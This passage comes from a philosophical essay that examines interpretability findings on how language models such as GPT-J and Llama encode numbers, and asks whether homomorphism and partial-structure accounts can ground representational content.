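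Levy and Geva therefore proposed that the model represents each digit on its own circle. Probes built on this idea recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B, while a circular probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then moved a number's position to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change 375 to 325, and asked the model to add 0. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, and a number close to it in about half.

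This proposal and the helix both represent the last digit on a circle with period 10, but they represent the tens differently. On a circle for the tens digit, 30 and 39 are at the same point and 40 is a full step away, whereas on the helix's circle with period 100, 39 and 40 are neighbours. The flipping experiment is consistent with both, because half a turn of either circle changes 375 to 325. The large share of near misses would fit a smooth circle at least as well as a set of separate digits.

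GPT-J's errors also fit the circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so that 157 and 177 get strong support whenever 167 does. They also tested whether the answers that were too low by 10 came from forgotten carries, but these were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

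Carrying does seem to be the problem in a harder task. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so at each digit it has to anticipate what the columns to the right will carry. They call what those columns contribute before rounding the "carry potential". In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

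The researchers propose that the model estimates this continuous value with some noise and then rounds it down. A potential of 0.98 should give a carry of 0, but noise can push the estimate above 1, which makes the digit one too high. As this predicts, errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number and were rare elsewhere. The activations in the last layer also changed gradually with the potential. The researchers count every digit that is off by one as a carry error, which assumes that the model adds up each column correctly. They report a check that supports this assumption.

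This result is compatible with the finding that GPT-J does not drop carries, because GPT-J produced each answer as a single token, with no lower digits left to predict. It also shows that a model can make errors in single digits without storing numbers digit by digit. A carry that is off by one in the tens column changes the answer by 10, which looks just like a misread digit.

The carry account does not extend to multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted it to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, and it fit worse than a constant error rate. They did find that when the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. They suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, as a code with a separate component for parity would allow.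 The pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models, which got most of the products wrong. Because the parity of the tens digit is different from the parity of the number, the effect would have to come from a code for single digits or from a circle with period 20.

### Range neurons as slow waves

Some heuristic neurons are clearly parts of the circles. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In one of the period-5 neurons that Feucht and colleagues describe, the first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Each neuron in the group pushes the activation in a particular direction on the period-5 circle, and the pushes add up to a vector that points to the correct remainder. A modulo rule could reasonably describe this neuron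 on its own, and that is consistent with the group as a whole using a circle.

Range neurons are harder to explain this way. A neuron that responds to the stretch from 50 to 80 on the circle with period 100 will respond equally to results between 50 and 80, between 150 and 180, and between 250 and 280. To respond only between 150 and 180, it needs something else to rule out the other two ranges, such as a longer wave or input from the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons in GPT-J raise and lower the logits with a period of about 200. However, they looked only at the 199 possible answers, and over that range any single hump or steady slope looks like a wave of roughly that length.

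The claim that the heuristics are parts of one code also risks being empty, because any pattern over a limited range of numbers is a sum of enough waves, even the pattern of a neuron that follows an arbitrary rule. The claim is informative only if the same few waves account for many neurons and changing those waves changes the answers. The six periods in Llama's layer 18 all divide 100, so a neuron that depended on those circles alone would repeat its response every 100 numbers. A neuron that picked out exactly the multiples of 13 could not depend on those circles alone, since 13 is a multiple and 113 is not. Nikankin and colleagues list such a rule, but their labels are too loose to show that any neuron follows it strictly.

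In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the input to each of the most important 1% of neurons with a formula made of lines and the same few waves, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. This kept about 75% of the accuracy that the real inputs gave. They did not repeat the test in Llama, and they remark that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found there look unlike any in GPT-J.

The two accounts may also describe different stages in Llama. The addition module is in layer 18, while the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24. In GPT-J, the later neurons extract the sum from the circles and turn it into scores for possible answers. If Llama works similarly, many of the heuristics convert a position on the circles into a numeral. Researchers could test this by altering the circles at layer 18 and checking whether the range neurons in layer 24 respond to the altered sum.

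Two papers from late 2026 complicate the case for the circles. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) extended the questions about months to intervals of up to 95 months, and Llama-3.1-8B got only 36.3% of them right. Training on correct answers raised this to 71.9% and made the base-10 circles cleaner, while circles with other periods hardly changed. The researchers then trained another copy without answers, only to bring its codes for the starting month and the interval closer to perfect circles, and its accuracy rose to 73.3%.

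That result is weaker support for the circles than it appears, because copying only the cleaner circles into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3%, no better than copying random directions. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must have changed something else that matters. The model may still use the circles, since the copied ones coded the two inputs, and cleaner inputs would not help in the many cases where the original model has the right sum but fails to convert it to a month.

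Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested many quantities, including operands, digits, carries and sums, in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. They asked whether each quantity was present in the activations at the equals sign, whether its representation had a definite shape, whether the shape remained after they removed related quantities, and whether the answer depended on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests. In 81%, the shape seemed to come from a related quantity. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since the last digit of a sum depends entirely on the last digits of the operands, but it means that a circle found by probing for one quantity may represent another.

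Removing the directions of a shape lowered accuracy on addition by an average of 15 percentage points in GPT-J but only 2 in Llama. The Llama figure probably understates the role of the circles, because it averages over layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28. Some of these layers come well before the model has combined the operands, and the average omits layer 18. Still, the figure is consistent with the earlier signs that a single code explains less of Llama's addition than of GPT-J's.

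Neither account shows where the model adds the two numbers in a plain sum. In the questions about months and hours, 17 of the 28 neurons in Llama's module compute a separate weighted sum for each number and multiply the two sums, which could supply the products that the trigonometric identity needs. In plain addition, all 28 mix both operands in both sums, and the model seems to have partly combined the operands before layer 18. A list of heuristics records which answers each neuron favours, but does not explain why so many loosely fitting rules together produce the right answer for 98% of two-digit sums. It is also unknown how the later layers turn 14 into February.

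## What exact homomorphism requires, and which heuristics meet it

Partial information about two numbers sometimes determines the same kind of information about their sum. If one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, their sum ends in 5, whatever the other digits are. But if both numbers are below 10, their sum may or may not be below 10. Algebra has standard, precise terms for this difference. We can use them to tell which heuristics could match addition exactly and which could not, however reliable the neurons were. Applying these terms to heuristic neurons goes beyond what the studies of those neurons report.

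### Preserving an operation

Suppose that a system can combine two states, *x* and *y*, into a third, written *x* ∘ *y*, and that a mapping *f* assigns a number to each state. The mapping is a homomorphism if

f(x ∘ y) = f(x) + f(y)

for every pair of states. Wooden rods are a simple example. To combine two rods is to lay them end to end, and *f* gives the length in centimetres. A 3 cm rod and a 4 cm rod make 7 cm, so combining the rods and then measuring gives the same result as measuring them and then adding.

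An isomorphism is a homomorphism that pairs the members of two sets one to one, with nothing left over on either side. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, describes a music class in which parents and children sit in a circle, each parent with one child. If one child is the next child to the left of another, then the first child's parent is also the next parent to the left of the second child's parent. A random pairing of children with adults would still be one-to-one, but it would probably not preserve who sits to the left of whom.

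A homomorphism need not be one-to-one, and philosophers differ over which way it should run. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, proposes that a mental state represents a state of affairs if and only if a homomorphism maps the elements of the mental state to those of the state of affairs. This allows several states to represent the same thing, as when a network has slightly different activations for 88 in a story and in a line of code. Ghins, in *Bas van Fraassen on Success and Adequacy in Representing and Modelling*, gives the example of a photograph, where the mapping runs from the scene to the picture and many points of the scene share one point on the paper. A last-digit code likewise maps 7, 17 and 27 to one state.

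### Remainders and ranges

A congruence is a way of grouping numbers so that if we replace a number in a sum with another from the same group, the new result is in the same group as the old one. Odd and even numbers form a congruence. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even.

The same is true of last digits. Any two whole numbers can be written as 10*p* + *r* and 10*q* + *s*, where *r* and *s* are their last digits. Their sum is 10(*p* + *q*) + (*r* + *s*). Since 10(*p* + *q*) ends in 0, the last digit of the sum depends only on *r* and *s*. A system that always gets the last digit right therefore exactly preserves addition modulo 10, which keeps only the remainder after division by 10. It could do this by representing digits as positions on a circle or by memorizing a table of one hundred entries.

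Addition usually doesn't respect a grouping of numbers into ranges. With bins of ten, 3, 4, 8 and 9 all fall in the bin from 0 to 9, but 3 + 4 = 7 stays in that bin while 8 + 9 = 17 falls in the next one. Moving the boundaries doesn't help. If a group contains two neighbouring numbers, say 150 and 151, and addition respects the grouping, then adding 1 to each shows that 151 and 152 must share a group, and so must 152 and 153, and so on without end. A congruence therefore can't include the range from 150 to 180. It can include a range of more than one number only if that range has no upper limit, as when we sort numbers into 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more".

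| Grouping | Does addition respect it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Yes | Odd + odd is always even |
| Last digit | Yes | Numbers ending in 6 and 9 always give a sum ending in 5 |
| Remainder after division by 13 | Yes | Remainders 5 and 10 always give remainder 2 |
| Last two digits together | Yes | Numbers ending in 88 and 79 always give a sum ending in 67 |
| Tens digit alone | No | 14 + 13 = 27, but 18 + 17 = 35 |
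| Bins of ten | No | 3 + 4 = 7, but 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Ends in 7, or does not | No | 1 + 2 = 3, but 3 + 4 = 7 |

Taking the tens digit of a number is not an exact homomorphism, because the tens digit of a sum also depends on the carry from the units. The two proposals about how models store numbers on circles differ in how they handle this carry. On a circle with period 100, adding angles gives the right position for the sum without another step. With a separate circle for each digit, as Levy and Geva propose, some other part of the network has to pass the carry from one circle to the next.

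The last row shows that a single neuron for answers ending in 7 does not preserve addition, even if it is always accurate. The homomorphism is a property of the whole set of ten last-digit states and how they combine. This suits a structural theory, which assigns contents to states as members of a set, but it means nobody can test for a homomorphism by looking at one neuron at a time.

The ten states also can't each stand for a single number. If the states for 7 and 8 stood for just those numbers, their combination would have to stand for 15, but it is the state for 5. The only mapping from these states to whole numbers that preserves addition assigns 0 to all of them, because combining ten copies of any state gives the state for 0, and adding ten copies of a number gives 0 only if the number is 0. So if the last-digit state for 7 has content because of this match, that content has to be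 "a number ending in 7", not 7.

Ghins distinguishes a weaker and a stronger definition of homomorphism for relations, and last digits satisfy only the weaker one. The weaker definition requires that whenever a relation holds among some things, the corresponding relation holds among their images. Since 36 + 59 = 95, the last digits 6 and 9 must give 5, and they do. The stronger definition, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes prefers for the philosophy of science, also requires the converse. Last digits fail this requirement because 6 and 9 also give 5 in false sums such as 36 + 59 = 85.

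### Why only 95 is left

A range can exclude those falsehoods. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path gives the last digit of 36 + 59 and another estimates the size of the sum. Suppose that the estimate limits the sum to ten consecutive integers, from 88 to 97. The only one that ends in 5 is 95. (The limits are an idealization, because the feature for sums near 92 has no sharp edges.)

Partial codes jointly fix a sum if no two possible sums fall in the same group under every code. A remainder after division by *m* and a range of *L* consecutive integers fix the sum if *L* is no greater than *m* and the range includes the sum. Different numbers with the same remainder are at least *m* apart, so such a range contains only one number with the correct remainder, the sum itself.

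Knowing a number's remainders for several divisors is equivalent to knowing its remainder for their least common multiple. The six periods that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama's layer 18 have a least common multiple of 100, so exact positions on all six circles would determine only the number's last two digits. An estimate that narrowed the answer to a range of up to 100 consecutive integers would then be enough to identify it.

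If the range is too wide, several numbers in it have the right last digit. The range from 85 to 97, for example, contains two numbers that end in 5, 85 and 95. The range from 150 to 180 contains four numbers that end in 0 and three that end in any other given digit. A network that relied only on these two heuristics would have to guess among the remaining candidates.

The width of the range also depends on how precisely the network estimates the operands. If it places 36 only in the thirties and 59 only in the fifties, the sum could be any of the nineteen integers from 80 to 98. These include both 85 and 95, and choosing between them is the same as deciding whether to carry. In general, if one operand is somewhere in a range of *v* integers and the other in a range of *w*, the sum can take *v* + *w* − 1 values. Narrower ranges of 35 to 39 and 55 to 59 give sums from 90 to 98, which leaves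 only 95. So a network can do without a carry if it places each operand within a range of about five integers.

An error in the estimate often doesn't change the answer. Any range of ten integers that starts between 86 and 95 contains 95 as its only number ending in 5. If the range starts at 96, the answer becomes 105, which is off by 10. With the range from 88 to 97, an error in the last digit makes the answer wrong by less than 10, since a last digit of 6 gives 96 and a last digit of 8 gives 88. If the range is narrower, say from 93 to 97, a last digit of 1 leaves no possible answer. A real network would still produce one, because its heuristics raise and lower scores and do not strictly exclude any number.

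Most of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by exactly 10, as they would be if the model got the last digit right and the rough size slightly wrong. The calculation also shows that a range neuron can be necessary for an exact answer without preserving addition. If such a neuron represents a range of results, it cannot do so because of an exact homomorphism between ranges and numbers.

### Sums beyond the largest number

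Even a model that never made a mistake could not fully match addition, because a network has a limited number of states that it can reliably tell apart. If each state stands for a different number, and the largest of these numbers, *N*, is greater than 0, then no state stands for *N* + *N*. Llama3-8B reaches this limit early for answers in one token, since it has no single token for 1300, the sum of 600 and 700.

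A finite set of states can avoid the problem by wrapping round, like a three-digit counter on which 600 plus 700 gives 300. But the states then match addition modulo 1,000 instead of ordinary addition. A straight line in activation space can in principle represent numbers of any size, but noise limits how many positions on it a network can tell apart. A model that writes its answer digit by digit can handle much larger numbers, though still only up to some limit.

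This limit applies to any finite system, whether or not it uses heuristics. An eight-digit calculator cannot display the sum of its two largest numbers, and people have finite memories and lifetimes. Denying numerical content to a network on this ground would mean denying it to the calculator and probably to the mathematician. It makes more sense to require an exact match on a fragment of arithmetic, such as all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 together with their sums up to 600.

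### Newman's objection

If nobody has specified the relations among the states, however, an exact match is very easy to find. Take the activation patterns that a model produces for a thousand different words, and label them from 0 to 999 in any order. Then define the combination of two patterns as the pattern whose label is the sum of their labels:

x ∘ y = f⁻¹(f(x) + f(y)),

where *f* gives the label of a pattern and f⁻¹ gives the pattern with a certain label. This matches addition exactly for every sum up to 999, although the model has not added anything. Shea shows that the same recipe works for any one-to-one mapping and any operation.

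The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. Demopoulos and Friedman reconstruct the argument in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Knowing only the structure of some things means knowing only that some relation among them has a certain pattern. But set theory counts every collection of pairs as a relation, so any set with enough members has a relation with that pattern. The only thing left to discover is how many things there are. Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his claim was "either false or trivial".

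As the coins and the macaques illustrated, if a structural match were enough for content, every sufficiently large set of activation patterns would represent the numbers. Williams accepts this for language models and argues that a match with some domain in the world may be coincidental and have no bearing on what the model does.

Refusing to count a mere list of pairs as a genuine relation makes no difference, as Demopoulos and Friedman show with an example of Newman's. Suppose that a list links one object to each of three others and contains no other links. If we label the first object with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters, we can describe the listed pairs in general terms, as exactly those whose labels come from different alphabets. Similarly, "has the label that is the sum of their labels" is a general description of the relation between the labelled activation patterns.

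Some philosophers think Newman's objection proves less than this. Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that it fails to show that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. If Russell meant only that some relations or other have a certain pattern, his claim does reduce to a count of objects. If he meant that people know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, his claim is far from trivial. This second reading still leaves a problem for theories of content, which are supposed to settle which objects a state is about.

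### The uniqueness problem

A set of mental states always maps homomorphically to more than one system of things, so a homomorphism alone cannot determine which system the states represent. Johnson calls this the uniqueness problem. It remains even when the relations among the states are fixed and genuine.

Suppose a network adds perfectly and we read its states as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If we double every reading, the match with addition is just as exact, since 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. The doubled reading also preserves order, but it fails for multiplication, because 2 × 3 = 6 would become 4 × 6 = 12. Fewer readings would therefore fit a code that a network used for both operations than one it used only for addition.

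Last-digit states are ambiguous in a similar way. If we multiply every reading by 3 and keep only the last digit, the state for 7 is read as 1, the state for 8 as 4, and the state for 5 still as 5. Addition is preserved, since 7 + 8, which ends in 5, becomes 1 + 4, which also ends in 5. Multiplying by 7 or 9 works as well, so there are four one-to-one readings, counting the original. In an actual model, the original reading seems the obvious choice because the state for 7 is active when the text contains numerals ending in 7, but this reason relies on a correlation between states and inputs, which goes beyond structure.

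Numerals are a harder case because written numerals, combined by the column method, have exactly the same structure as numbers combined by addition. Even a perfect structural match therefore cannot show that a state represents the number 95 rather than the numeral "95". Within pure mathematics, someone could reasonably reply that this doesn't matter. Shea notes that roles in structures fully characterize mathematical entities, so there is no mathematically relevant difference between isomorphic systems. This reply is less helpful when a model applies a number to something else, as Llama does in counting months, because seven months and fourteen months are different intervals even if a doubled reading has the same structure.

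### Natural and causally active relations

A common reply to Newman's objection is to restrict which relations count. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) says that if a structure can represent the world relative to any relations, representation is likely to be trivial. If only natural relations count, the objection does not arise, at least at first sight, because there are far fewer of them.

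It is difficult to say what makes a relation natural. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a version of Newman's problem in 1928 and proposed admitting only "founded" relations, which are natural and can be experienced. He suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman reject as absurd. Bueno and Meier instead interpret founded relations as real physical relations and argue that structuralism can use them to avoid Newman's objection. Other philosophers hope to replace natural relations with notions such as physical necessity, but Yudell (2010) argues that this approach still needs natural relations.

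Neural networks are an easier case than Russell's physical world. Newman objected that nobody could compare the importance of relations if they knew only which things the relations connected. Researchers know much more about the relations among activations, because they can change one activation and measure the effect on another. When Feucht and colleagues swapped the starting month just before layer 18, the answer changed accordingly. No comparable mechanism takes the patterns for two arbitrary words and produces the pattern for the word whose label is the sum of their labels.

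This reply rules out the thousand labelled patterns. It defines one structure by what the network does and the other by what addition is. Shea emphasizes that an exact match between the two is then a very demanding requirement, and adds that the system must also exploit the match. But restricting the structure to causally active relations does not solve the uniqueness problem, because the doubled reading fits the same causal relations.

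### When the active relations are heuristics

In a network that does arithmetic by heuristics, some relations have causal effects but are not natural. The division neuron for results of 1, 2, 7 or 8 affects the scores of answers, but those four numbers have nothing obvious in common. A theory that admits only natural relations would have to ignore this grouping, even though it helps to explain the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reports a similar objection from Demopoulos, who points out that a theory can make significant claims about relations that are not natural. The ablation experiments support such claims about heuristics.

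If causal activity is enough, the strange relations are admissible. Shea illustrates the consequence with honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. In a simplified version of the code, the distance is 300 m divided by the number of waggles, so three waggles mean 100 m. Shea compares this rule with an arbitrary list in which one waggle means 75 m, two mean 300 m and three mean 60 m. If bees had flown the listed distances and found nectar there, the list would have given the dances their content just as well. But the rule also gives a distance for six waggles, 50 m, and the list has no entry for six.

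Heuristics differ in how well they meet this standard. A memorized table of last digits has only one hundred entries, but it extends to numbers the model has never added, because every number ends in one of ten digits. Rotation on a circle extends in the same way, and it is also about as natural as a relation among activations can be. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 can respond to new pairs of operands whose sum is in that range, but it does not help with sums near 500. The model needs other neurons for those, and the first neuron does not determine what they should be like.

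Restricting the relations to causally active ones also doesn't settle how finely to divide the network. The later layers as a whole turn the states for two operands into a state for the result, and this is a causal relation too. If every result were correct, this relation would match addition exactly on the tested fragment, whether the neurons used circles, ranges or a complete table of sums. That would satisfy Cummins, whose adding machine only has to produce the right display. At the level of single neurons, almost nothing would match. A defender of the structural view therefore needs a separate reason to prefer one level to the other.

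Actual models do not match exactly at the coarser level either, since even Llama3-8B gets some additions wrong. We could exclude those sums and call the rest an exact match, but then no answer could count as a mistake.

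## Partial structures and partial isomorphism

Leaving a network's wrong answers out of the comparison with addition looks like cheating unless there is a principled way to do it. The "partial structures" approach in philosophy of science is a formal method for leaving cases open. Newton da Costa, Steven French, Otávio Bueno, James Ladyman and others developed it to describe scientific theories that are incomplete or fit the evidence only in part. It goes back to a 1986 paper by da Costa, Irene Mikenberg and Rolando Chuaqui.

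The approach belongs to a tradition that describes a scientific theory as a family of mathematical models instead of a set of sentences. Bas van Fraassen, a leading philosopher in this tradition, calls a theory empirically adequate if the observed phenomena are isomorphic to parts of one of its models. Bueno, French and Ladyman (2002), in *On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical*, respond to two complaints about this definition. The first is that it is too generous, because some isomorphism always exists between structures of the same size, which is Newman's objection again. The second is that it is too strict, because scientists have accepted theories as empirically adequate without an isomorphism. Applying mathematics to physics raises a similar problem, since physicists usually carry over only part of a mathematical structure.

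### An addition table with two gaps

Physicists sometimes compare the atoms of a gas to billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only the balls have colours, and the balls may have other properties that nobody has yet checked for in the atoms. The philosopher Mary Hesse called these the positive, negative and neutral parts of an analogy.

A partial relation divides cases in the same way. It consists of three sets. R1 contains the cases where the relation holds, R2 those where it does not, and R3 those left open. Every case belongs to exactly one set, and if R3 is empty, the relation is ordinary. A partial structure is a set of things with partial relations among them.

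Addition is a relation among three numbers that holds when the third is the sum of the first two. The table below leaves two sums open.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | ? | 8 |

If every answer has to be a whole number from 0 to 8, there are 225 combinations of two operands and an answer. The 23 filled cells account for 23 combinations in R1, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and 184 in R2, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The two blank cells account for the remaining 18, which are in R3.

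A completion is an ordinary structure that keeps everything already settled and fills in the rest. With nine possible values for each blank, the table has 9 × 9 = 81 completions. Defenders of the approach also require a completion to make certain accepted sentences true, such as known laws. If one of these is that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, both blanks must have the same value, and only 9 completions remain. The successor rule leaves only one, even without that law. Since 3 + 3 = 6, 3 + 4 must be the next number, 7, and since 4 + 2 = 6, 4 + 3 must also be 7. A rule that a larger operand always gives a larger sum would also be enough, because both answers would have to lie between 3 + 3 = 6 and 4 + 4 = 8.

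French (2021), in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms*, calls a sentence quasi-true in a partial structure if it is true in at least one completion. "3 + 4 = 7" is therefore quasi-true. But without any accepted sentences about addition, "3 + 4 = 2" is quasi-true as well. "2 + 2 = 5" is quasi-false because the table already has 4 in that cell. (Some theories of vagueness use the stricter standard of truth in all completions.)

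Carnier, in *A Partial Model Theory and Some of Its Applications*, proves that every partial structure has a completion if there are no accepted sentences to satisfy. The proof fills every gap in an operation with the same arbitrary element, so it could set both 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 to 0. The only reason to choose 7 over 0 comes from the accepted sentences, not from the values already defined.

### Rules that a patchwork might enforce

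Scientists choose the accepted sentences for a scientific theory. If no one chooses them for a network, something in the network has to determine them. Otherwise the 81 tables remain rival candidates for what its states represent.

It is not enough for a network to conform to a rule such as commutativity, since it might answer 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 alike only because two separate groups of neurons both happen to produce the right answer. If the network enforces commutativity, changing one answer should change the other. Researchers could test this by training a model to answer 3 + 4 with 8 and checking whether its answer to 4 + 3 also changes.

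Some proposed mechanisms would enforce such rules. On a circle with period 10, the order of two turns makes no difference, and adding 1 always moves the position by 36 degrees, so commutativity and the successor rule both hold for last digits. But if a memorized table has separate entries for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, one can be wrong while the other is right. Llama3-8B also has neurons that respond only to the first operand, for instance when it is even, so nothing obvious forces the model to treat the two operands alike.

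Heuristics can also fill a gap without any general rule. Suppose one neuron favours odd results and another favours results from 6 to 8. Only 7 fits both, so together they give the answer to 3 + 4. But they don't help with 4 + 5, because 9 is outside the second neuron's range, whereas the successor rule gives 9 once 4 + 4 = 8 is in the table.

### Matching one partial structure with another

A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping *f* between two partial structures such that, for all *x*, *y* and *z*,

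R1(x, y, z) if and only if R1′(f(x), f(y), f(z)), and

R2(x, y, z) if and only if R2′(f(x), f(y), f(z)),

where R1′ and R2′ belong to the second structure. Open cases must therefore correspond to open cases. The table with two blanks is not partially isomorphic to the full table, because 3 + 4 is open in one and settled in the other. Lutz sees a similar problem in science. If a theory settles a question that the data leave open, the two are not partially isomorphic, although going beyond the data is what scientists usually want a theory to do.

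A partial homomorphism is less demanding. It replaces "if and only if" with "only if", so that settled cases in the first structure must match settled cases in the second, but the second may settle more. It also need not be one-to-one. Bueno and colleagues introduced it partly because a model and a set of data usually contain different numbers of things. For an operation, the condition is

f(x ∘ y) = f(x) + f(y) wherever x ∘ y is defined.

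The table with two blanks meets this condition, since its 23 filled cells agree with ordinary addition.

The mapping from numbers to their last digits meets the condition if we treat addition as an operation, but not if we treat it as a relation. It fails the condition for relations, as it failed the stronger definition of homomorphism, because the last digits of a false sum can still be consistent with addition. For example, 36 + 59 = 85 is false, but 6 + 9 does end in 5. A defender who wants to give last-digit states their content in this way should therefore use the version for operations.

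In *Partial Model Theory as Model Theory*, Lutz (2015) shows that every partial isomorphism is an ordinary isomorphism between two corresponding ordinary structures. The translation replaces the partial relation with two ordinary ones, "settled as the sum" and "settled as not the sum". Newman's objection and the uniqueness problem therefore apply to partial structures too.

Blank cells make the uniqueness problem worse. With 23 cells filled, there is only one way to match nine states one-to-one with the numbers from 0 to 8 so that the filled cells agree with addition. If only the sums that include 0 are filled, the numbers from 1 to 8 can be assigned to the other states in any of 40,320 ways, because adding 0 leaves every number unchanged. If no cell is filled, every mapping is a partial homomorphism, even from the states of a network that cannot add.

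Bueno and colleagues accept that two structures have more partial isomorphisms between them than full ones, but reply that scientists' aims and expectations rule out the uninteresting ones. This is a reasonable answer for a physicist choosing a model, but it does not help explain the content of an activation pattern that nobody reads. Aims and expectations already have content, so appealing to them leads back to the regress that Shea described.

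### A wrong answer is not a gap

Suppose a network answers 3 + 4 with 8. In the network's table, 3 + 4 = 8 belongs to R1, but in arithmetic it belongs to R2. This one error breaks a partial isomorphism or a partial homomorphism, just as it would break an exact match.

Quasi-truth also works badly when the network's table contains errors. The successor rule requires 3 + 4 to be one more than 3 + 3, so no completion can obey the rule and contain both 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 4 = 8. If the rule is among the accepted sentences, the table has no completions, and so no sentence is quasi-true in it, not even "0 + 0 = 0".

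Language models that fail at sums usually give a definite wrong number. GPT-J's wrong answers, for example, are often off by exactly 10. An investigator can restore the match by moving the wrong answers into R3, which for Llama3-8B would leave about 3% of additions open. But moving enough wrong answers into R3 also makes Pythia-6.9B's subtraction table partially homomorphic to subtraction, even though the model gets 96% of subtractions wrong.

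The deletions also remove information about the network. A blank does not show whether the network was off by 1 or by 100, or whether it was adding badly or correctly computing another function that differs from addition only in those cells. An open case cannot count as a mistake, because the structure contains no answer that could be wrong. A defender could count the network's answer of 8 as an error by saying that the states represent the completed table, with 7 in the blank cell, but this again requires a rule that selects 7, and that rule cannot come from the investigator.

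### Who leaves a case open

In the original applications, the investigators leave cases open. French describes R1 as containing the cases that "we take to" belong to the relation, and Carnier says that a partial structure models a domain based on what is known and unknown about it. In correspondence with Lutz, Bueno similarly suggested that partial structures describe scientists' uncertainty about aspects of a theory. Lutz objected that partial structures would then describe scientists' beliefs, and that the description of a theory would have to change whenever scientists accepted more of it.

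The objection is more serious for a theory of content. If R3 contains the sums that researchers have not yet tested, then testing 3 + 4 would change what the network's states represent, even though the network had not changed. So open cases can help determine content only if facts about the network make them open.

Open cases are hard to find in a model's output. A language model assigns a logit to every token after every prompt, and barring exact ties, one token has the highest. Even when Llama3-8B has no single token for a sum, it still outputs something. We could call a sum open when two answers have nearly equal logits, but we would have to choose a threshold for "nearly equal".

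Individual neurons are more promising, because an inactive neuron adds nothing to the residual stream and so neither raises nor lowers the logit of any number. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is inactive during a subtraction with the result 200. If other neurons raise the logit of 200 and this one adds nothing to the logit of 160, the effect is the same as if it had lowered 160 relative to 200, so the network has no clear boundary between rejecting an answer and leaving it open.

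It also matters which relation the three sets divide. Lutz complains in a talk abstract that all the alleged applications of partial structures have relied on imprecise paraphrases in ordinary language, and especially on an ambiguity in the word "relation". In a language model, the relation could be between prompts and answers, between states in neighbouring layers, or between a neuron's activation and the scores it changes, and the same sum can be settled under one of these relations but open under another.

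### Pincock's pendulum

An investigator might reply that the wrong answers can be ignored, as physicists ignore friction in a first model of a pendulum. French (2003), in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation*, holds that partial isomorphisms can accommodate both idealization and approximation. But Pincock (2005), in *Overextending Partial Structures*, argues that they cannot account even for simple idealizations.

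French reconstructs the argument using a pendulum. If a physicist ignores friction and air resistance and assumes small swings, the graph of the pendulum's position and momentum is an ellipse. A real pendulum slows down, so its path on the graph spirals inwards. The physicist can add an error term that widens the ellipse into a tube, and a partial isomorphism can then hold between such tubes and the actual path. But a different mathematical description, with no physical reason behind it, can produce exactly the same tubes and therefore the same partial isomorphism, so the partial isomorphism cannot be used to tell which idealization is the good one.

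French accepts that scientists have to look beyond the formalism to rank idealizations. They know from experiments that friction is small enough to ignore in most situations, and he thinks it absurd to expect a formal framework to contain such knowledge. This is a fair defence of partial structures as a tool for describing science, but it means conceding that the formalism alone cannot rank idealizations, and that matters for content. Two investigators could arrive at the same table with the same two blanks, one because the network has no reliable way of doing those sums, and the other by deleting two confident wrong answers. Since the mapping to addition is the same in both cases, we would need facts about the network's mechanism or training to prefer one table to the other, and content would then depend heavily on those facts.

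French's discussion of the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model shows how much the sorting depends on the model's purpose. Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if people only want about 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves. French puts this assumption about people's preferences in R1 because the model's purpose is to show what would happen if it were true. Nobody knows whether it is true of actual neighbourhoods, which might otherwise suggest putting it in R3.

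An engineer could similarly treat a language model as if it added perfectly and ignore its errors. The engineer's idealization may be useful, but it does not by itself make the network's states represent sums, just as a physicist's modeling the pendulum's motion as an ellipse does not make the pendulum represent one.

### Blanks and rough answers

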